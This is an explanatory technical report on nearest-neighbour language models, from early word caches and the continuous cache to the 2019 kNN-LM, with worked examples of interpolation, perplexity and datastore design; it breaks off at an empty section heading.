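# Nearest-neighbour language models and the continuous cache, and their limits in reasoning about retrieved text

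## Next-token prediction and the three ways to add retrieved text

A nearest-neighbour language model predicts the next word of a text using both what it learned in training and a stored collection of text. The system searches the collection for the passages most similar to the current one, records which word followed each of them, and averages that record with the model's own prediction. The best-known design, the kNN-LM of 2019, searches a large fixed collection. An earlier relative, the continuous cache of 2016, searches only the part of the current document that the model has already processed. Both can be added to a trained model without retraining it, which is their main appeal. However, the retrieved passages affect the prediction only at the last step, as probabilities, after the model has finished its own computation. How serious this limitation is depends on what the earlier steps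 do.

### From text to probabilities

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words before it. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens. Current language models are neural networks, large assemblies of simple arithmetic units with anywhere from under a billion to many trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set the weights by pretraining, in which the network predicts each token in an enormous body of text and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Fine-tuning continues this training on new data, adjusting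 some or all of the pretrained weights. In work on retrieval, the base model is the pretrained model whose weights stay fixed when retrieval is added.

Nearly all of today's large models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, commonly 12 to 96 or more, each of which recomputes every vector. Near the top of the stack, the vector at the last position represents the text so far. This is the context vector, which papers also call a hidden state or a representation. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) describes language modelling as two subproblems: mapping the preceding text to a vector of fixed size, and using that vector to predict the next word. A retrieval method can use the vector from the first step without changing the second.

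The second step is short. The model holds one vector for each token in its vocabulary. It multiplies the context vector by that token's vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products, which gives the token a single score, its logit. Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

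p(w) = exp(u_w) / Σ_v exp(u_v)

Here u_w is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, gives an example with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and the softmax gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax changes how peaked the distribution is. A temperature of 0.5 raises "all" to 0.59, and a temperature of 10 lowers it to 0.27, close to an even split. To write text, the system picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the context and repeats the process.

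Attention makes the context vector informative. It is the step in each block that combines information from different parts of the text. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with the fragment "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", where the vector for "it" has to draw on both "chicken" and "road" because the pronoun could refer to either. At each position, the network computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at that position and at every earlier one. A softmax turns the comparison scores into weights, which the network uses to compute a weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values. The rest of the block transforms this sum, and the next block repeats the operation on the updated vectors, so each layer can build on connections made in the one before. A sentence early in the input can therefore change how the network processes a sentence near the end. Attention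 works only on text that the network is processing, so it can't use a passage that is merely stored in a database and has no vectors in the network's layers.

### Perplexity

Researchers usually score next-token prediction by perplexity, where lower is better. They run the model over text that it did not see in training, take the probability it gave to each token that came next, average the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and take the exponential of the average. Suppose a test text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, their average is 1.39, and its exponential is 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the model did as well, on average, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

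A very low probability for a single true token can raise perplexity a lot. If the third token's probability had been 0.001 instead of 0.125, the perplexity would be 20, even with the other two predictions unchanged. A probability of zero for any true token makes the perplexity infinite.

Jurafsky and Martin trained three word-counting models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used the previous word had 170, and the one that used the previous two words had 109. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, because splitting text into different tokens changes the average. They also warn that a better perplexity does not guarantee better performance at a task such as translation, though the two usually improve together.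 The second warning matters for nearest-neighbour models because they first became known for their perplexity results.

### Finding neighbours and averaging distributions

Texts that call for similar continuations tend to have context vectors that are close together, so nearest-neighbour search can find such texts. Given a query vector, the search returns the k closest stored vectors, where distance is typically the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries, or the square root of that sum. A nearest-neighbour language model searches a datastore of key-value pairs, in which each key is a context vector and each value is the token that followed that context. Attention also uses the terms "key" and "value", but its values are vectors that go on to further processing rather than tokens.

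Measuring the distance to every stored vector finds the exact nearest neighbours, but it is far too slow for a collection with hundreds of millions of entries. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes faster methods. Some divide the space into regions and search only the promising ones. Others convert vectors into short binary codes. A third group links each vector to its neighbours in a graph and follows the links, and a fourth replaces vectors with compressed approximations. Most of these methods have a small chance of missing a true neighbour.

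From the values of the retrieved pairs, the system forms the neighbour distribution, written p_kNN, which gives more probability to a token if it followed close neighbours. On its own this distribution is a poor predictor, because every token absent from the retrieved values gets exactly zero. The remedy is linear interpolation, a weighted average of two distributions:

p(w) = λ · p_kNN(w) + (1 − λ) · p_base(w)

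The mixing weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and p_base is the base model's distribution. Well before neural language models, speech researchers used linear interpolation to combine word-count models with different context lengths. They chose the weights by trying values on held-out text, as people still do.

Suppose the retrieved neighbours in the earlier four-word example give a probability of 0.8 to "the" and 0.2 to "all". With λ at 0.25, "the" rises from 0.33 to about 0.45 and "all" falls from 0.44 to 0.38, so "the" becomes the most likely word. "Your" and "that" get no probability from the neighbours, so each keeps three quarters of its former probability.

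That last figure is a general limit. However bad the neighbours are, no token loses more than the share λ of its base probability, so at λ = 0.25 the perplexity can rise by at most a third. The possible gain has no such limit. In the earlier three-token text, with base probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.001, if the neighbours give no probability to the first two tokens but 0.8 to the third, mixing lowers the first two to 0.375 and 0.1875 and raises the third to about 0.2. The perplexity falls from 20 to about 4.1, even though two of the three predictions got worse. A method can therefore greatly improve perplexity by raising the probability of a few tokens that the base model considered very unlikely.

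Mixing also cannot make a token likely if both the base model and the neighbours assign it a low probability, because a weighted average never exceeds the larger of its two inputs.

### Where the retrieved text enters

Averaging at the end is one of several ways to bring stored text into a prediction. Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, sort retrieval systems by whether the text enters at the input, in the intermediate layers or at the output. *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution* (2024) uses the same division. What a model can do with retrieved text also depends on whether the network was trained to use it. Combining the two criteria gives three methods: output mixing, prompt retrieval and trained integration.

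**Output mixing** is the averaging just described. No layer of the network processes the retrieved passages. The search supplies only the tokens that followed the retrieved contexts, with their distances, and these are used after the softmax. The method requires no training of the network, only a choice of λ and a few search settings. The survey of knowledge-oriented retrieval correctly classifies the kNN-LM under integration at the output, but a later passage on reasoning inconsistently describes kNN-based methods as using attention to integrate neighbouring information across documents. In Khandelwal and colleagues' formulas, attention helps produce each context vector from its own text but plays no part in combining the search results.

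The datastore is large because it holds one vector for every token of the collection, whereas other systems can store one for each passage of about a hundred words. Output mixing also requires access to the model's probabilities, and the kNN-LM needs the model's context vectors as well. Companies that offer a model only as an online service often expose neither, and *A Survey on RAG Meeting LLMs* (2024) gives this as the reason most systems built on such models put the retrieved text in the input.

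In **prompt retrieval**, a search engine finds relevant passages, a program places them before the user's question, and the model processes everything as one text. Every layer computes on the retrieved tokens, and attention can relate any of them to the question and to each other. This method also requires no training, since the weights stay fixed and only the input and the vectors computed from it change. People now usually call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, although the system that introduced the name in 2020 did involve training. The passages take up room in the input and make each prediction require more computation, and the model may not use them well. Asai and colleagues describe the interaction between retrieved text and an unmodified model as shallow, and list the symptoms as statements that the passages do not support, distraction by irrelevant text, and trouble handling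 information from several passages at once.

**Trained integration** changes the network so that its internal layers learn to work with retrieved text. RETRO, for instance, adds attention layers that let the vectors of the current text draw on separately encoded passages. This design needs new components and a lot of training, and Asai and colleagues consider these requirements a barrier to wider use. Other systems, such as REALM and the original RAG, keep the passages in the input and train the model and the retriever together.

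Some methods don't fit neatly into one of the three categories. TRIME, a relative of the kNN-LM, mixes at the output but trains the network to account for the mixing. Contrastive decoding runs the model once with the retrieved text in its input and once without, then raises the probability of tokens that the text made more likely. The survey of knowledge-oriented retrieval treats this as a correction applied to the output. This report groups it with prompt retrieval because it classifies methods by whether the network's layers process the retrieved text.

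*A Survey on RAG Meeting LLMs* argues that the simplicity of output mixing "limits the model's ability to reason about the retrieved text". Suppose the collection contains the sentences "The Severn Bridge opened in 1966" and "The Humber Bridge opened in 1981", and the text to continue is "Of the Severn and Humber bridges, the first to open was the". The correct continuation is "Severn". If the search matches the position just before the date in each sentence, the neighbour distribution consists of the two dates. Mixing then raises the probability of the dates, which do not fit, and lowers that of "Severn". If both sentences are in the prompt instead, a capable model can use attention to compare the dates.

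A system that mixes at the output might partly get around this limit by first writing out both dates, with the neighbours' help on each, so that the base model can process them as part of its text. The base model would still have to make the comparison alone, using only the text already there.

How much is lost when retrieved text affects only the final probabilities depends partly on how often a task requires facts to be combined before the next token, and partly on how well the alternatives combine them. The alternatives may not do this well. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) suggests that retrieval at the top of the network, as in the kNN-LM, may favour surface-level help over help with meaning, and that retrieval in lower layers could allow more sophisticated use of the text. But in the paper's analysis of RETRO, which uses retrieved text in lower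 layers, the benefit also seemed to be mostly surface-level.

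## Cache models, 1990 to 2017

A word that has appeared once in a document is much more likely than usual to appear again. In *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016) give the example of "tiger", which makes up 2.8% of the words on its own Wikipedia page, about 750 times its share of Wikipedia as a whole (0.0037%). A model with fixed weights learns something close to the overall frequency. A cache model also keeps a record of recent words, turns that record into a probability distribution, and averages it with the base model's distribution.

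### Counting recent words

The idea came from speech recognition, where a language model helps choose between words that sound alike. Kuhn (1988), in a McGill University master's thesis titled *A Cache-Based Natural Language Model for Speech Recognition*, imagined a system that has just recognised "the old" and must choose between "man" and "band". If "man" followed "the old" 10% of the time in the training text and "band" 1% of the time, the system will choose "man", even if the speaker has mentioned a band in several recent sentences but no man. Kuhn took the remedy and its name from cache memory, the small, fast store where a computer keeps recently used data. Kuhn and de Mori (1990) published a journal version under the same title, and later papers usually cite that version.

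The simplest form is the unigram cache, which counts single words and ignores their context. A word's probability is the number of times it occurs in the cache divided by the total number of words in the cache. Kuhn kept a separate cache of the last 200 words for each of 19 parts of speech, and used separate text to fit a mixing weight for each cache. On about 230,000 words of British English, the caches cut perplexity from 332 to 107. With one weight shared by all the caches, the lowest perplexity was 118.

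However, the base model was weak because it ignored which words had come before. It predicted the next part of speech from the previous two, then weighted each word by its frequency within that part of speech. Kuhn also kept test texts of the same genre together, which let words cached from one text help with the next, and acknowledged that random order would have given a worse result. Later gains over stronger models were smaller. Clarkson and Robinson's 1997 paper, *Language Model Adaptation Using Mixtures and an Exponentially Decaying Cache*, reported a 14% reduction over a model that used the previous two words, with a cache in which each word's influence faded with time.

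The fitted cache weights were highest for words such as articles and pronouns, although Kuhn had expected caches to help most with nouns and verbs, which come in bursts as topics change. Kuhn argued that the cache for a small category nearly always contains all its words, whereas a noun is often missing from its cache and then gets a cache probability of zero. *Speech Recognition and the Frequency of Recently Used Words* reports that, in preliminary tests, the next singular noun was in its cache only 25.8% of the time. A cache weight of 0.2 raised the probability of these nouns by an average factor of 2.3, but a weight of 0.9 lowered it by a factor of 1.5.

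### The continuous cache

A unigram cache raises the probability of "tiger" by the same amount after "the Bengal" as after "she drank the". Grave and colleagues built a cache that takes account of the context, for use with recurrent networks, the leading language models of the time. A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time and keeps a single context vector, which it updates at every word and uses to predict the next one. Because the vector has a fixed size, older information tends to fade. Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, give the example of a person whose name appears once and is needed again two paragraphs later. The network has to preserve the name through every update in between, and often fails when the name is rare, whereas a cache stores the name outside the network.

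At each position i, the base model computes a context vector h_i, and the next word of the text, x_{i+1}, then becomes known. The system stores the two as a pair. At the current position t, it takes the dot product of h_t with every stored vector, the same entry-by-entry multiplication and sum that produces a logit. It multiplies each dot product by a number θ, takes the exponential, adds up the results for each word, and divides by the total:

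p_cache(w) = Σ_{i: x_{i+1} = w} exp(θ h_t · h_i) / Σ_i exp(θ h_t · h_i)

The upper sum runs over the stored pairs whose word is w, and the lower sum runs over all the pairs.

The parameter θ sets how much similarity matters and acts as an inverse temperature. Suppose the cache holds three pairs. "Tiger" followed two contexts whose dot products with the current one are both 1, and "river" followed one context whose dot product is 3. At θ = 0 every exponential equals 1, so the formula counts words exactly as the unigram cache does, giving "tiger" 0.67 and "river" 0.33. At θ = 1, "river" gets 0.79 and "tiger" 0.21, because one close match now outweighs two distant ones.

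Grave and colleagues compared two ways of combining the cache with the base model. The first was linear interpolation with a fixed mixing weight λ. The second, global normalisation, adds the cache's exponentials to those of the logits before dividing by the total:

p(w) ∝ exp(u_w) + Σ_{i: x_{i+1} = w} exp(θ h_t · h_i + α)

Here α is a constant that sets the overall strength of the cache. Under this rule, the cache's share of the final probability varies from word to word and increases with closer matches. Linear interpolation still did slightly better. Its perplexity was 74.6 against 74.9 on the validation text of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper articles, and 72.1 against 73.5 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It was also easier to apply, so Grave and colleagues used it in their other experiments.

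### Why the lookup needs no training

The cache uses the dot product of two context vectors to measure their similarity, although nobody trained the network for this purpose. The measure is useful because the network also predicts words with dot products. The logit of a word w is h_t · o_w, where o_w is the model's vector for w. Whenever w comes next in the training text, training adjusts the weights to increase this product, which pushes the context vector towards o_w. Two contexts that are both likely to precede "tiger" therefore tend to have vectors that point in similar directions, with a large dot product. The only values left to tune on held-out text are θ and λ. The quality of the matches depends on the base model, since a model that confuses two contexts will also give them similar vectors.

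It also matters which word each vector is paired with. The continuous cache stores each vector with the word it was used to predict, so the current vector and the stored ones all represent expectations about a next word. The pointer sentinel model, a similar method that Merity and colleagues developed independently, pairs each vector with the word the network has just processed. Because that word might be repeated, the current vector is one of the candidates. Its dot product with itself is its squared length, which would strongly bias the model towards repeating the latest word. Merity and colleagues therefore trained an extra layer to turn the current vector into a separate query, which is compared with the stored vectors. The continuous cache doesn't have this problem, because the current vector isn't paired with a word until the next word is known.

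The pointer sentinel model also learns how much to rely on recent words. It adds a trained vector, called the sentinel, as a candidate alongside the recent positions, and a softmax divides the probability among all of them. The sentinel's share, g, becomes the weight of the network's ordinary prediction, and the rest goes to the recent words. If no recent position matches the query well, g is high and the pointer has little effect. The mixing weight therefore changes at every word, depending on what the window contains.

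The pointer sentinel model's learned lookup brought little measurable advantage over an untrained cache. On WikiText-2, Grave and colleagues reached a perplexity of 81.6 with an untrained cache of 100 words, and the pointer sentinel model reached 80.8. On the Penn Treebank the figures were 72.1 and 70.9. The base networks were not identical, so these small differences are weak evidence of which lookup is better. The untrained cache was much easier to enlarge because it needs no training over the whole window. With 2,000 words, its perplexity on WikiText-2 fell to 68.9.

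### What the cache gained

Grave and colleagues tested the cache on four collections of text, with these perplexities:

| Collection | Training words | Base model | With cache | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.93 million | 82.3 | 72.1 | 12% |
| WikiText-2 | 2.1 million | 99.3 | 68.9 | 31% |
| text8 | 17 million | 121.8 | 99.9 | 18% |
| WikiText-103 | 103 million | 48.7 | 40.8 | 16% |

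WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 have the same test articles, so comparing them shows how the cache's benefit changes as the base model improves. The cache reduced perplexity by 31% on WikiText-2 but by only 16% on WikiText-103, which has about 50 times as much training text. The extra training text also helped more than the cache did. The WikiText-103 model had a perplexity of 48.7 without a cache, compared with 68.9 for the WikiText-2 model with one, even though the WikiText-103 model had to choose from a vocabulary eight times as large.

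The cache helped most on LAMBADA, a set of short passages from novels in which the task is to predict the last word. The passages were chosen so that people could guess this word from the whole passage, 4.6 sentences on average, but not from the last sentence alone. The cache cut perplexity from 4,088 to 138 on the development set, but raised it from 94 to 129 on a control set of ordinary passages.

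The two sets differ in how often the answer appears earlier in the passage. It does so in more than 83% of the development passages but only 14% of the control passages. Suppose that the cache contains the right word in a share f of cases, and that the base model gives the word almost no probability in those cases. The part of the average log-probability that depends on the mixing weight is then

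f · log λ + (1 − f) · log(1 − λ)

which is highest when λ = f. If the base model does give the word some probability in those cases, the best weight is lower. For a cache that holds only the passage, the best fixed weight is therefore at most about 0.83 on the development set and 0.14 on the control set. The weight actually used must have been at least 0.27, since a smaller one could not have raised the control perplexity from 94 to 129, even if the cache had been wrong every time. No single weight suits both sets. Grave and colleagues suggested making it depend on the context vector, and later nearest-neighbour models adopted mixing weights that vary by token.

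The improvement on the development set is weak evidence of understanding. If a passage has 75 words and the answer occurs once, a unigram cache gives it a probability of 1/75. At λ = 0.3 the final probability is at least 0.004, about 16 times what a perplexity of 4,088 implies, even though the cache has only raised the probability of every word in the passage. The LAMBADA paper had already reported that adding a plain cache to a word-counting model lowered its perplexity from 3,125 to 768. The continuous cache does considerably better, so matching contexts does help to pick out the right word, but its perplexity of 138 is still high for passages where people reliably found the answer.

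### The unbounded cache

A cache of a few thousand words is useful only if the recent text resembles what comes next. Grave, Cisse and Joulin (2017), in *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary*, removed the size limit and stored every context vector and following word that the model had met since the start of the test. At each word, the system retrieves only the closest stored vectors, usually 1,024, and weights them by distance:

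p_cache(w) ∝ Σ_{i ∈ N(h_t), x_{i+1} = w} K(‖h_t − h_i‖ / θ(h_t))

N(h_t) is the set of retrieved neighbours, ‖h_t − h_i‖ is the distance between two vectors, and K is a function that typically falls as distance grows. The scale θ(h_t) is the distance to the furthest retrieved neighbour, so it is larger where stored contexts are sparse. If all vectors have length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their dot product, so with a bell-shaped K and a fixed scale the formula becomes that of the continuous cache.

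The system uses FAISS, an open-source search library, to run an approximate search. It divides the stored vectors into 4,096 clusters and searches only the eight nearest to each query. It also compresses each vector by replacing short pieces of it with the closest entries in a small table.

Grave, Cisse and Joulin trained a small network on 2 million words of news from 2007 and tested it on text of several kinds, 10 million words at a time. These are some of the perplexities:

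| Test text | Base model | Local cache | Unbounded cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2008 | 237.6 | 234.5 | 191.4 |
| News, 2011 | 268.8 | 265.2 | 214.3 |
| Political and economic commentary | 342.7 | 288.5 | 191.1 |
| Web pages | 689.3 | 593.4 | 383.4 |
| Wikipedia | 1,003.2 | 316.5 | 337.4 |
| Books | 687.1 | 240.3 | 237.2 |

The local cache (the continuous cache of 2016) did about as well as the unbounded cache on Wikipedia and books, though it held far less. Documents in those two collections were intact, so the most useful text was nearby. In the other collections the sentences were in random order, so the few thousand words before a sentence had little to do with it, but the unbounded cache could find similar contexts anywhere in the earlier text. On other news from 2007, the same kind of text as the training data, the unbounded cache cut perplexity from 220.9 to 166.5, while a local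 cache made no significant difference. Retrieval from a large store can therefore help when the recent text does not, even if the subject is the same as in the training data.

Some of these gains probably reflect the weakness of the base model, which was trained on only 2 million words. The test also kept every rare word, whereas most benchmarks replace rare words with a single "unknown" marker. Between 2.3% and 5.9% of the test words had never occurred in training. The base model could give such a word only a tiny default probability, but a cache can predict it properly after one appearance. Searching the cache also slowed processing, from about 80 seconds per 10 million words for the base model to between 433 and 562 seconds for the unbounded cache. This was still faster than a local cache of 10,000 words that compared every entry.

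### Attention as a built-in cache

Caches became much less useful once transformers replaced recurrent networks. Khandelwal and colleagues added a continuous cache to a transformer with 247 million parameters and tested it on WikiText-103. Perplexity fell from 18.65 to 18.27, a 2% reduction, compared with 16% for the recurrent network trained on the same collection. The transformer's attention layers could already use at least 1,536 tokens of earlier text for each prediction, which covers most of what a cache of 2,000 words would hold.

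They can also use that text in much the same way as a cache does. An induction head is a pattern of attention, spread over two layers, that finds an earlier place in the text resembling the current one and copies the token that came next. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, worked out what such a circuit computes. In the first layer, attention copies the preceding few tokens into the vector at each position. In the second, it compares the latest tokens with those that preceded each earlier token, and gives each earlier token s a weight that depends on the number of matches, m_s. In the simplest version, where every match counts equally, the prediction is

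p(w) = Σ_{s: x_s = w} exp(β m_s) / Σ_s exp(β m_s)

This is the formula of the continuous cache, with the number of matching tokens in place of the dot product and β in place of θ. At β = 0 it is also a unigram cache. When β is very large, only the longest matches count, and the circuit copies whatever followed them. At intermediate values, it combines evidence from longer and shorter matches. The early speech models combined contexts of different lengths with weights fixed in advance, but here the weighting depends on the sequence, with exact matches dominating when there are any and shorter matches used otherwise.

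D'Angelo and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can implement this calculation, then trained small transformers on artificial sequences with a vocabulary of five tokens. The trained networks, including one of standard design, developed the predicted attention patterns. This is good evidence about the mechanism, but it doesn't show how much induction heads contribute to a large language model's predictions, or that they explain the 2% figure. The transformer was also a far better model overall, with a perplexity of 18.65 against 48.7, and the WikiText comparison had already shown that the cache's gain shrank as the base model improved. Induction heads and the better base model may each explain part of the figure.

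Neither rules out that a model could benefit from text its attention can't reach. The unbounded cache had shown that retrieving similar contexts from far outside the recent text could help, and in 2019 the kNN-LM tested this on a transformer, retrieving from the training set.

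## The nearest-neighbour language model of 2019

Khandelwal and colleagues built the kNN-LM on the hypothesis that recognising when two contexts should have the same next word may be easier than predicting that word. Any English speaker can tell that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" lead to the same continuations, even without being able to name a Dickens novel. A language model has to do both. If it is better at recognising similar contexts, its context vectors will group them correctly even where its predictions are poor, and looking up what followed those contexts should improve the predictions.

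Their choice of datastore makes this a fairly direct test. The caches of 2016 and 2017 stored text that the base model processed during evaluation, so part of their benefit came from new information. In their main experiments, Khandelwal and colleagues stored only the base model's training text, so any improvement had to come from using that text differently.

### Building the datastore

The system runs the trained base model once over the collection, without changing its weights. At each position i it saves a pair:

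k_i = f(c_i), v_i = w_i

Here c_i is the text up to that position, f(c_i) is the context vector the network computes for it, and w_i is the token that came next. In slides for a 2020 conference talk, Khandelwal and colleagues illustrate this with contexts such as "Obama was senator for", stored with "Illinois", and "Obama was born in", stored with "Hawaii". When the system later meets "Obama's birthplace is", it looks for the stored vectors closest to the vector for this new context. The pass over the collection takes a fraction of the computation needed for one round of training on the same text, because training also has to work out how to adjust every weight.

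Storage is the larger burden. The datastore for WikiText-103 has 103,225,485 entries and takes up 400 gigabytes of disk, according to the notes Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues published with their code. Each token's key is a list of 1,024 numbers, which takes up 4,096 bytes at four bytes per number.

A transformer computes many vectors at each position, and any of them could serve as the key. Each block first runs attention and then passes the result through a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Before each of these steps comes layer normalisation, which rescales the entries of a vector to a common average and spread. Khandelwal and colleagues tried several vectors from the last block, with these perplexities on the WikiText-103 validation text:

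| Vector used as the key | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No datastore | 17.96 |
| Input to attention, before normalisation | 17.14 |
| Input to attention, after normalisation | 16.76 |
| Input to the feed-forward network, before normalisation | 17.06 |
| Input to the feed-forward network, after normalisation | 16.06 |
| Output of the block | 17.07 |
| Output of the block, normalised | 17.01 |

Every choice of key helped, but the normalised input to the feed-forward network helped about twice as much as the block's output, which is the vector the model uses to predict. Khandelwal and colleagues suggested that the last feed-forward network concentrates on prediction, while attention contributes more to representing the context, which would fit their hypothesis. With the feed-forward input as the key, the earlier explanation of why the continuous cache needs no training applies only loosely. That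 explanation relied on stored vectors feeding directly into the logits, and here the feed-forward network comes between the key and the logits.

Some of the differences in the table may reflect the scale of the vectors rather than the quality of the matches. The kNN-LM turns distances into probabilities without a temperature, so the scale affects how strongly the closest match dominates. Xu, Alon and Neubig found in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) that a temperature of 1, which is the same as having none, happened to be close to the best value for the 2019 set-up.

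The system searches the datastore using FAISS with 4,096 clusters, as the unbounded cache did. It learns the cluster centres from a random sample of a million keys and compresses each key from 4,096 bytes to 64. For each prediction it searches the 32 clusters nearest to the query and returns 1,024 neighbours. Building the index for WikiText-103 took about two hours on one processor, and scoring the 250,000 tokens of validation text took about 25 minutes, or roughly 170 tokens a second.

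Compressing the keys makes the distances slightly inaccurate. For WikiText-103, Khandelwal and colleagues used the compressed keys only to find the neighbours, then recomputed the distances from the full keys, which lowered validation perplexity from 16.5 to 16.06. On their larger collections, they used the approximate distances throughout, for speed.

### From distances to probabilities

Let q be the context vector of the current text and N the set of retrieved neighbours. The neighbour distribution is a softmax over negative squared distances, with the shares of neighbours that carry the same token added together:

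p_kNN(w) = Σ_{i ∈ N, v_i = w} exp(−‖q − k_i‖²) / Σ_{i ∈ N} exp(−‖q − k_i‖²)

The system then mixes this distribution with the base model's by linear interpolation, using a single λ for every token.

Suppose the search returns three neighbours at squared distances 1, 1.5 and 3, and the tokens that followed them were A, A and B. The exponentials are 0.368, 0.223 and 0.050, which add up to 0.641. A gets the first two, so p_kNN(A) is 0.591 / 0.641, or about 0.92, and p_kNN(B) is about 0.08. A third token, C, followed none of the neighbours and gets zero. Suppose also that the base model prefers B. At λ = 0.25 the mixture is:

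| Token | Base model | Neighbours | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.381 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.394 |
| C | 0.30 | 0 | 0.225 |

A's probability has nearly doubled, which lowers perplexity if A is the true next token. But B is still the most likely token, so a system that always picks the top choice would still write B. With these numbers, A overtakes B only when λ is above about 0.26.

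As in the earlier three-token text, mixing can help on average even when it makes most predictions worse. The logarithm of the true token's probability rises by 0.64 if A is correct, but falls by 0.24 if B is correct and by 0.29 if C is correct. In situations like this one, the average improves if the neighbours are right more than about three times in ten.

Adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves p_kNN unchanged, because the extra factor appears in both sums and cancels. Neighbours at squared distances of 101, 101.5 and 103 would give A the same 0.92. p_kNN therefore depends on how close the matches are relative to one another, not on whether any of them is close, so a fixed λ gives poor matches the same share of the final probability as excellent ones.

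### Retrieving the model's own training text

Khandelwal and colleagues used the same design of base model throughout, with 16 layers and 247 million parameters. Their main test perplexities were:

| Test text | Base model's training text | Base model | Datastore | With datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | WikiText-103 | 18.65 | WikiText-103 | 16.12 |
| Books | Books | 11.89 | Books | 10.89 |
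| Wikipedia | 100 million tokens of Wikipedia | 19.59 | 2.87 billion tokens of Wikipedia | 13.73 |
| Books | 2.87 billion tokens of Wikipedia | 34.84 | Books | 20.47 |

The first two rows test the hypothesis most directly, because the datastore adds no new text. On WikiText-103, retrieval cut perplexity by 14%. The best previous perplexity without extra training data was 17.40, and the kNN-LM beat it even with only eight neighbours per prediction. Perplexity kept falling with more neighbours, up to the 1,024 that Khandelwal and colleagues used. The books experiment checked whether encyclopedia articles, with their stock phrases, were unusually easy to look up. Retrieval reduced perplexity on books too, though by a smaller 8%.

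Adding a continuous cache to the kNN-LM lowered its WikiText-103 perplexity further, to 15.79. The cache reduced perplexity by 0.33 here and by 0.38 when added to the base model alone, so its benefit overlapped very little with the datastore's. This makes sense because the cache holds the current article, while the datastore holds other articles.

These results show that the model had not learned all the useful information in its training text, or at least that its output step did not use all of it. They are weaker evidence for the stated reason, that judging similarity is easier than prediction. Xu and colleagues later traced part of the gain to causes that do not require retrieval.

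Much larger models also benefit from searching their training data. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, trained five models of increasing size and then let each one search the datasets its training text came from. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, retrieval raised the smallest model's accuracy from 49% to 61% and the largest's from 76% to 82%. To match these scores without retrieval, the models would have needed almost five times as much training computation on average, though the largest would have needed only 2.9 times as much. The gains were similar after Fang and colleagues removed retrieved documents that overlapped with the exam questions.

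The result supports the premise behind the 2019 experiment, that training on a text does not extract everything useful from it. It doesn't show how well output mixing would do on the same exam, because the models used prompt retrieval, which let them read and combine the passages.

### A datastore in place of training

Khandelwal and colleagues also tested whether retrieving from text that a model had not seen could replace training on it. They trained one model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and another on the full 2.87 billion, which lowered perplexity from 19.59 to 15.17. When they gave the first model a datastore made from the full collection, its perplexity fell to 13.73. A datastore of 1.6 billion tokens was enough to beat the fully trained model, and perplexity was still falling at the largest datastore size. The best mixing weight rose as the datastore grew.

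Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that a small collection may be enough for learning good context vectors, with a large one needed only for lookup. Their comparison supports this for one network size. Both models had 247 million parameters, and a larger network might have learned more from the 2.87 billion tokens. They doubled the number of training steps for the full collection, which gave a slightly stronger baseline, but changed nothing else. They also did not report results for the model trained on the full collection with the datastore added, which would show whether retrieval and further training are substitutes or add to each other.

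The method reduces training but requires more storage. At 4,096 bytes per key, the full keys for 2.87 billion tokens would occupy nearly 12 terabytes. Compressed to 64 bytes each, they still occupy about 184 gigabytes, which the model must search again for every token it predicts.

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, studied the same trade-off with prompt retrieval. They trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, and gave each one datastores of different sizes. Their main measure was the perplexity of the correct answer to a question, rather than of running text. In the median case, a datastore with one token per model parameter gave 91% of the largest gain they observed, and enlarging it up to 20 times further added little.

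For a model the size of the 2019 one, that would put most of the benefit within the first 250 million tokens, whereas the kNN-LM was still improving at more than ten times that many. The tasks may explain the difference. One good passage can be enough to answer a question, but a language model must make a new prediction at every token of running text, and a larger datastore makes a close match more likely each time.

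Singh and colleagues also compared new text with text from the model's own training set. The training text preserved between 72% and 92% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from having the information available when answering. This agrees with the first two rows of the 2019 results.

Singh and colleagues also found that smaller and less trained models usually gained more from retrieval, as measured by the perplexity of the right answer. But larger and better-trained models gained more when multiple-choice questions were scored by whether the model picked the right option. A perplexity gain is therefore a poor guide to a gain in correct answers.

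### Moving to another kind of text

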